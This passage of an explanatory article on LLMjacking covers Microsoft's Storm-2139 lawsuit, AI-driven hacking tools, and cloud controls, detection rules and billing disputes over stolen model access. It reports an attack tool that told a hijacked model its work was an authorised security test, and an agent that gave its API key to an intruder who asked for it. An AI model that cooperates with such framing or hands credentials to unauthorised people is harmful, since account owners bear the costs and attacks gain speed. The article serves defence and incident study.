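- Alan Krysiak, of the United Kingdom
- Ricky Yuen, of Hong Kong
- Phát Phùng Tấn, of Vietnam

Microsoft divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted them and supplied access, often at several price levels; and users, who made the images. The roles seem to have overlapped. Microsoft's diagram lists Yadegarnia as a provider, for example, but the complaint says he controlled de3u's source code.

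The complaint also covers people whom Microsoft did not name, including an alleged provider it places in Austria and seven users. Microsoft accuses four of the users of making harmful images. The other three, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, allegedly used the stolen access at someone else's expense but do not seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules.

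Microsoft had identified another of the original John Does as an Illinois resident but dropped its claims against that person, keeping the right to refile them. It said it wanted to avoid complications if a criminal case followed.

#### The legal claims

The amended complaint makes seven claims, most of which do not depend on what the images showed:

- **Computer Fraud and Abuse Act:** the defendants entered Azure's computers without authorisation and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.
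- **Digital Millennium Copyright Act (two claims):** they got around the technical measures that protect Microsoft's copyrighted software, and they supplied others with the means to do so. Microsoft counts its API-key system among those measures.
- **Lanham Act:** the images carried hidden data naming Microsoft as their source, which could mislead people about the company's involvement.
- **Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO):** the defendants ran a continuing enterprise that committed wire fraud and fraud with stolen access credentials.
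- **Trespass to chattels:** they interfered with Microsoft's computers, which the law treats as personal property.
- **Tortious interference:** they disrupted Microsoft's contracts with its customers by using up funds in the customers' accounts.

As an alternative to proving its actual losses, Microsoft asks for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations under each copyright claim, or $500,000 to $6.25 million per claim. The statute sets the range per violation, so these totals don't measure how much the thieves used. The complaint puts the value of the stolen service only at more than $5,000, the threshold for the computer-fraud claim, and gives no customer's bill. The case is therefore much better evidence of how a resale network was organised than of what the theft cost.

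#### Where the case stands

There appears to be no publicly reported judgment or criminal charge against the defendants. In February 2025 Microsoft said it was preparing criminal referrals to authorities in the United States and abroad. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases with entries up to June 2026, describes the seizure but mentions no arrest, charge or judgment for Storm-2139, which it also calls FizzDogg. The list does report such outcomes for other cases, including arrests in Nigeria in one phishing case and prison sentences in Egypt in another. The omission therefore suggests there were none for Storm-2139, though prosecutors can keep charges sealed.

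The preliminary injunction gave Microsoft control of a website but did not decide whether the allegations were true. The use of the first stolen keys had stopped before the lawsuit. Microsoft says the defendants would have kept using them after September 2024, three months before it sued, if it had not cancelled and replaced the affected customers' credentials.

### Use in cyberattacks

By 2026 there was also evidence that people were using others' AI models to develop or carry out attacks. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a case that Sysdig observed on 12 June. Someone had connected an automated hacking tool to a model server that was open to the internet and required no password. The tool used the model to decide what to do at each stage, from identifying a target's software to trying to break in. The developer kept adding and rewriting parts of the tool during the first session,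 which lasted about eight and a half hours. The tool connected again two days later.

The case involved no stolen key, so it is LLMjacking only in the broader sense that Sysdig had adopted by then. Its connection to hosted models is indirect. The tool sometimes requested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models by name, although the open server offered none of them. Clark concludes that its operator had built it to work with various models and had switched from paid services to free computing power. The same design would work with a stolen key.

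Every target that Sysdig saw was on a private network, and they seem to have been practice systems, some of which the operator had set up. The tool's instructions described the task to the model as an authorised security test. Clark regards this as a way to keep the model cooperative. The description may also have been true for the practice targets, even though nobody had authorised the use of the server. Clark acknowledges that the purpose is unclear and could be legitimate. The operator was developing an attack tool at the expense of the server's owner, who is the only known victim.

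On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in real attacks that use AI, with incidents in several sectors. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes attackers as increasingly automating their work. The NCSC's warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, is about "agentic offensive frameworks", software in which an AI model plans and carries out the steps of an attack. Security teams originally used such software to test their own defences.

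The NCSC attributes the lower cost of these attacks to the wide availability of the frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency added that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. AI made the attacks faster, more persistent and easier to run in large numbers.

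This is the most direct official link between resold model access and hacking, but it does not show how much of the rise depended on stolen accounts. The NCSC's phrase does not distinguish attackers who use resellers from those who download open models and need no reseller. Resellers also get some of their supply from free trial credit and shared subscriptions. A reseller lets an attacker use a hosted model without an account in the attacker's own name. If the provider detects the hacking and closes the account, the attacker loses only one route to the model, and the account's owner may have to explain the activity.

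## How cloud providers and customers detect and stop it

In Permiso's honeypot, AWS noticed the leaked key on the first day, but thieves could go on using Bedrock for another six weeks.

### AWS's response to Permiso's leaked key

Permiso published a timeline of what AWS did in 2024:

| Date | AWS's action | Effect on the thieves' use of Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June | Found the key on GitHub, opened a support case and emailed Permiso | None |
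| 1 August | Flagged the key again and applied a quarantine policy | None, because the policy didn't cover Bedrock |
| 6 August | Blocked the account's use of Bedrock, about 35 hours after requests surged | Ended it |
| 2 October | Added Bedrock to the quarantine policy | Blocks model calls with quarantined keys from then on |

The quarantine policy lists actions that AWS forbids to a user whose key has leaked. AWS says the policy is meant to limit fraud that leads to unauthorised charges without affecting the customer's existing resources. In August 2024 the policy stopped a thief from creating users or starting machines, which would have hampered a cryptojacker, but an LLMjacker doesn't need to do either.

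AWS told Krebs on Security that its services were "operating securely, as designed" and that Permiso's researchers had ignored "fundamental security best practices" by publishing a key, then chosen not to act on its warning. Permiso agreed that it had received several alerts, but Ahl said the restrictions on the key did nothing to stop the abuse of Bedrock.

Both accounts are accurate. An owner who cancelled the key after the first email would have avoided the surge, which came 41 days later. But a quarantine is most useful when the owner misses the email or doesn't act on it, and this one was in place four days before the surge. If it had covered Bedrock, Permiso would have avoided most of its $3,500 bill. AWS never called the omission a flaw, but it fixed it in an edit that AWS dates to 2 October, the day before Permiso and Krebs on Security published. The current version still blocks model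 calls, so a customer's own chatbot also stops working if it uses the quarantined key.

Other providers also look for leaked or misused keys. OpenAI said in 2023 that it revokes keys it finds in public code, and Microsoft replaced the stolen Azure keys involved in its lawsuit. A customer reports in *Urgent Request for Remediation and Compensation Plan*, a post on Google's developer forum, that Google suspended a project for activity consistent with hijacking and warned that the project's keys might have been published. The project had run up $1,900 in charges by then.

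### Protecting keys and limiting what they can do

In the Laravel case, a software update would have kept the attackers off the server. The other common source of keys is published code. Secret scanners search code for strings that look like credentials, and they work best before a programmer publishes the code. Attackers first probed Entro's bait keys after 17 minutes on average, so an overnight scan may come too late.

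Leaked temporary credentials stop working once they expire. A program running on AWS can take on a role, which is a set of permissions that comes with short-lived credentials, so nobody needs to store a permanent key in its code. AWS argued for this approach in its statement to Permiso, saying that it leaves no permanent key to leak.

An attacker who controls the server can still use its temporary credentials until they expire, and can often fetch new ones. AWS describes an investigation in which an intruder using a role called "webdev" tried and failed to create a new user, then signed in to the web console six minutes later. About 80 minutes after that, the intruder listed the available models and called one within six minutes.

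The next defence is least privilege, which means giving each key only the permissions its program needs. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a three-person agency that usually paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took permanent keys from one of its machines and ran up $14,000 of Claude use in a day. The agency had been experimenting with a chatbot built for Haiku, Anthropic's small, cheap model, and expected to pay less than $100, but its keys had full access to Bedrock. If the keys had been limited to Haiku, the attackers could still have stolen them but could not have used them to run the more expensive models.

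A company with many AWS accounts can use a service control policy to limit what anyone in those accounts can do. The policy can deny access to Bedrock where nobody needs it, or allow only approved models. AWS recommends listing the approved models and denying everything else, because a list of banned models needs an update whenever a new model appears.

These policies matter more now that most Bedrock models need no activation. Anthropic still requires a form, but it adds little protection inside a large company because approval for the organisation's main account automatically covers the accounts under it. If one team gets approval this way, a thief who steals a different team's key may also be able to use Claude.

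AWS customers also have to protect Bedrock's new API keys, which come in short-term and long-term versions. Long-term keys bring back the risk that temporary credentials remove. AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Bedrock* includes a policy that blocks the creation and use of long-term Bedrock keys across an organisation. According to AWS's *Control permissions for generating and using Amazon Bedrock API keys*, administrators can't prevent someone from generating a short-term key, but they can stop it from working.

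### Quotas, alerts and hard caps

A quota limits how fast a thief can spend, but not the total. Sysdig based its worst case of $46,080 a day on Bedrock's default quota of 500,000 tokens a minute. With a quota of 10,000 tokens a minute, the same calculation gives $922 a day. A thief with enough permissions can ask AWS for a higher quota, and *Resource Hijacking*, an entry in AWS's catalogue of attack techniques, advises customers to watch CloudTrail for such requests.

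A spending alert only tells the owner after the money is spent, and on AWS it can arrive late because billing data lags by up to 24 hours, according to InfoQ. If the agency's $14,000 built up evenly over the day, the thief passed the $100 expected for the whole chatbot in about ten minutes, but an alert might not have gone out until the next day. AWS customers can also set a budget action that automatically cuts off permissions when spending crosses a threshold, but it relies on the same late data, so it isn't a hard cap. An alert based on CloudTrail can go out within minutes because it responds to the model calls.

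InfoQ also suggests using AWS's Cost Anomaly Detection to watch Bedrock separately from the rest of the account, but that may not work for Claude. *Bedrock and a hard place*, in The Register, describes a customer who ran up a $30,000 bill using Claude on Bedrock without a warning from the tool. AWS bills Claude through its online marketplace, and the tool doesn't cover marketplace charges. An interviewee named Quinn told The Register that he does most of his work with Claude directly through Anthropic, which offers real-time billing, cut-offs and a separate limit for each key. These controls come closer to a hard cap, but a thief who uses up the limit also stops the owner's programs.

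A cap helps only if it works as the customer expects. The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* describes a developer named Danan, who said he had set spending caps with Google. He was still charged $10,138, nearly all of it for generating videos and images, which his product doesn't do. While he was looking for the cause, he was charged another $5,000 in five minutes. At that speed, even a prompt alert would have saved only part of the money.

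### Signs of theft in the logs

One sign that appears before the spending starts is the validation error that attackers in the Laravel case provoked to test stolen keys. Brucato published a detection rule that raises a warning whenever a model call fails this way. Programmers cause the same error when they mistype a setting or format a request badly, so a single error proves little. It is more suspicious if it comes from an unfamiliar IP address or from a key that has never used Bedrock.

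Security teams often ignore failed calls to limit alerts, which would hide these tests. For about a month in 2024, failed calls also looked successful in CloudTrail. Brucato (2024) reports in *Bedrock Slip* that validation errors disappeared from the log entries after 8 July and that AWS announced a fix on 9 August. Sysdig's largest burst of traffic, 61,000 requests on 11 July, falls in that period. If Sysdig counted those requests from CloudTrail, the total may include some that failed.

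Permiso flags long-term access keys that call any of several Bedrock functions, such as the one that submits the use-case form, that normally run only when a person clicks through AWS's web console. Access keys are meant for programs, so such a call suggests a script that imitates the console. Permiso also flags a long-term key if the program using it identifies itself as a web browser. The first rule probably catches fewer thieves today, because most models no longer need the activation steps it monitors.

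*AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key*, a rule on detection.fyi, looks for the use of a long-term key to list the available models and then call one. It doesn't depend on activation. A thief might follow this sequence in an unfamiliar account, but so might a developer trying Bedrock for the first time.

The most obvious sign is request volume. GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, looks for unusual model use. A jump from a few requests to thousands stands out in a quiet account but is much harder to spot in a busy one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lost $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks in March 2026, or about $29,000 a day. Woollacott (2026), in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, explains that a researcher was running AI agents on a personal server behind a login page. A flaw in the AI-written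 app turned the login off without warning, and the attacker then asked an agent for its API key and got it.

METR often runs large evaluations, so its staff were used to the error messages that heavy use produces. According to The Stack, its credits were also free, so it had no growing bill to notice and, in the words of its security update, "no natural token spend ceiling".

#### Does Converse escape CloudTrail?

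In 2024 AWS introduced Converse, a new way to send requests to Bedrock models, and attackers were using it within 30 days. AWS confirms that CloudTrail records these calls, and in its account of the "webdev" intruder, a Converse entry was the proof of unauthorised use. CyberInsider wrongly reported that Converse let attackers bypass CloudTrail, apparently because it misread Sysdig's research. Sysdig had written that a Converse call doesn't create an entry named "InvokeModel", the name of the older method, and its example showed a CloudTrail entry named "Converse" instead.

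Brucato's detection rule from May 2024 matches only InvokeModel, so it would miss the same test made through Converse. But a permissions policy that denies InvokeModel also blocks Converse.

CloudTrail doesn't record model calls made through bedrock-mantle, the newer entry point to Bedrock, unless the customer turns on this logging and pays for it, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*. The entries also carry a different source name, so rules written for the older entry point won't find them.

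#### The MITRE and AWS catalogues

Security teams use shared catalogues of attack methods to check what their detection rules cover. The best known is ATT&CK, run by the non-profit MITRE. Sysdig reports that MITRE has added LLMjacking to it. AWS created its own entry, "Bedrock LLM Abuse", on 15 October 2024 and filed it under the ATT&CK technique for resource hijacking. In the entry, AWS warns investigators that CloudTrail classes model calls as read-only, so filtering the log to show only account changes hides them.

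### Whether to store prompts

Invocation logs are the only records here that show an owner what a thief asked the model. Ahl called the logging "a deterrent" because some thieves check for it and avoid accounts that have it on. But it can't deter thieves who don't check. Permiso kept logging on throughout and still received more than 75,000 requests.

The main objection to logging is privacy, because the logs also keep the full text of legitimate use, which may include customers' personal details or a company's plans. AWS requires customers to store the logs in the same account as the models, so an intruder with broad permissions may be able to read them. Logging is also turned on separately for each region, so a company that enables it only in the regions it normally uses will have no record of what a thief does in the others.

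An intruder can also delete the logging configuration. Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Delete Model Invocation Logging Configuration* rule detects the deletion in CloudTrail, though an administrator reorganising the logs would also trigger it. A company can reduce the risk of deletion by denying most users permission to change the setting.

Prompt logging is easiest to justify in accounts that aren't supposed to use AI models, because they have no legitimate prompts to expose and any entry suggests misuse. In accounts that handle sensitive conversations, CloudTrail alerts provide much of the same warning without storing the text.

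### Who pays the bill

According to AWS's catalogue entry, the holder of a compromised account is responsible for the charges. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases handled by Mandiant, its incident-response business. By late 2026, some victims had been charged more than $100,000 in a single day (Sugue, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, 2026), more than twice the daily worst case Sysdig had calculated for Claude 2. Attacks can cost up to $1 million, according to the title of eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026). These cases were serious enough to need Mandiant's help, so they don't indicate what a typical victim loses.

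Providers sometimes reduce a bill, but the public cases don't show a consistent rule. InfoQ reports that AWS cut a charge from $6,531 to $1,894 after a customer's own AI agent, not a thief, mistakenly rented far too many machines. InfoQ doesn't say whether the agency with the $14,000 Claude bill got any money back. METR owed nothing because the developer had given it the credits.

Several Google customers have publicly described their disputes. In February 2026, someone used a stolen key to run up $82,314 in charges in 48 hours on the account of a company that normally spent $180 a month on Google's Gemini models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. Maruccia reported in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that the company, a team of three developers in Mexico, said Google had not offered to reduce the bill. Google also initially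 refused Danan a refund, telling him it had found no evidence of fraud. These accounts come mostly from the victims, and customers who get a quick refund have less reason to post on a forum or contact a reporter.

Some of these customers also dispute that the leak was their fault. Websites that show a Google map often include a Google API key in the page, where any visitor can read it. If the owner hasn't restricted the key to maps, it may also work for Gemini once someone turns Gemini on in the same project. Danan said he had followed Google's advice when he exposed his key.

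In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a member of a Brazilian family that owns a tyre shop blames the family's $14,000 debt on an unrestricted API key and on AI Studio silently enabling Gemini. The family received an automated warning two hours after the attack, but the charges took ten hours to appear in the billing data. Google began fully enforcing restrictions on unrestricted keys on 19 June 2026, nine days after the family's card was charged.
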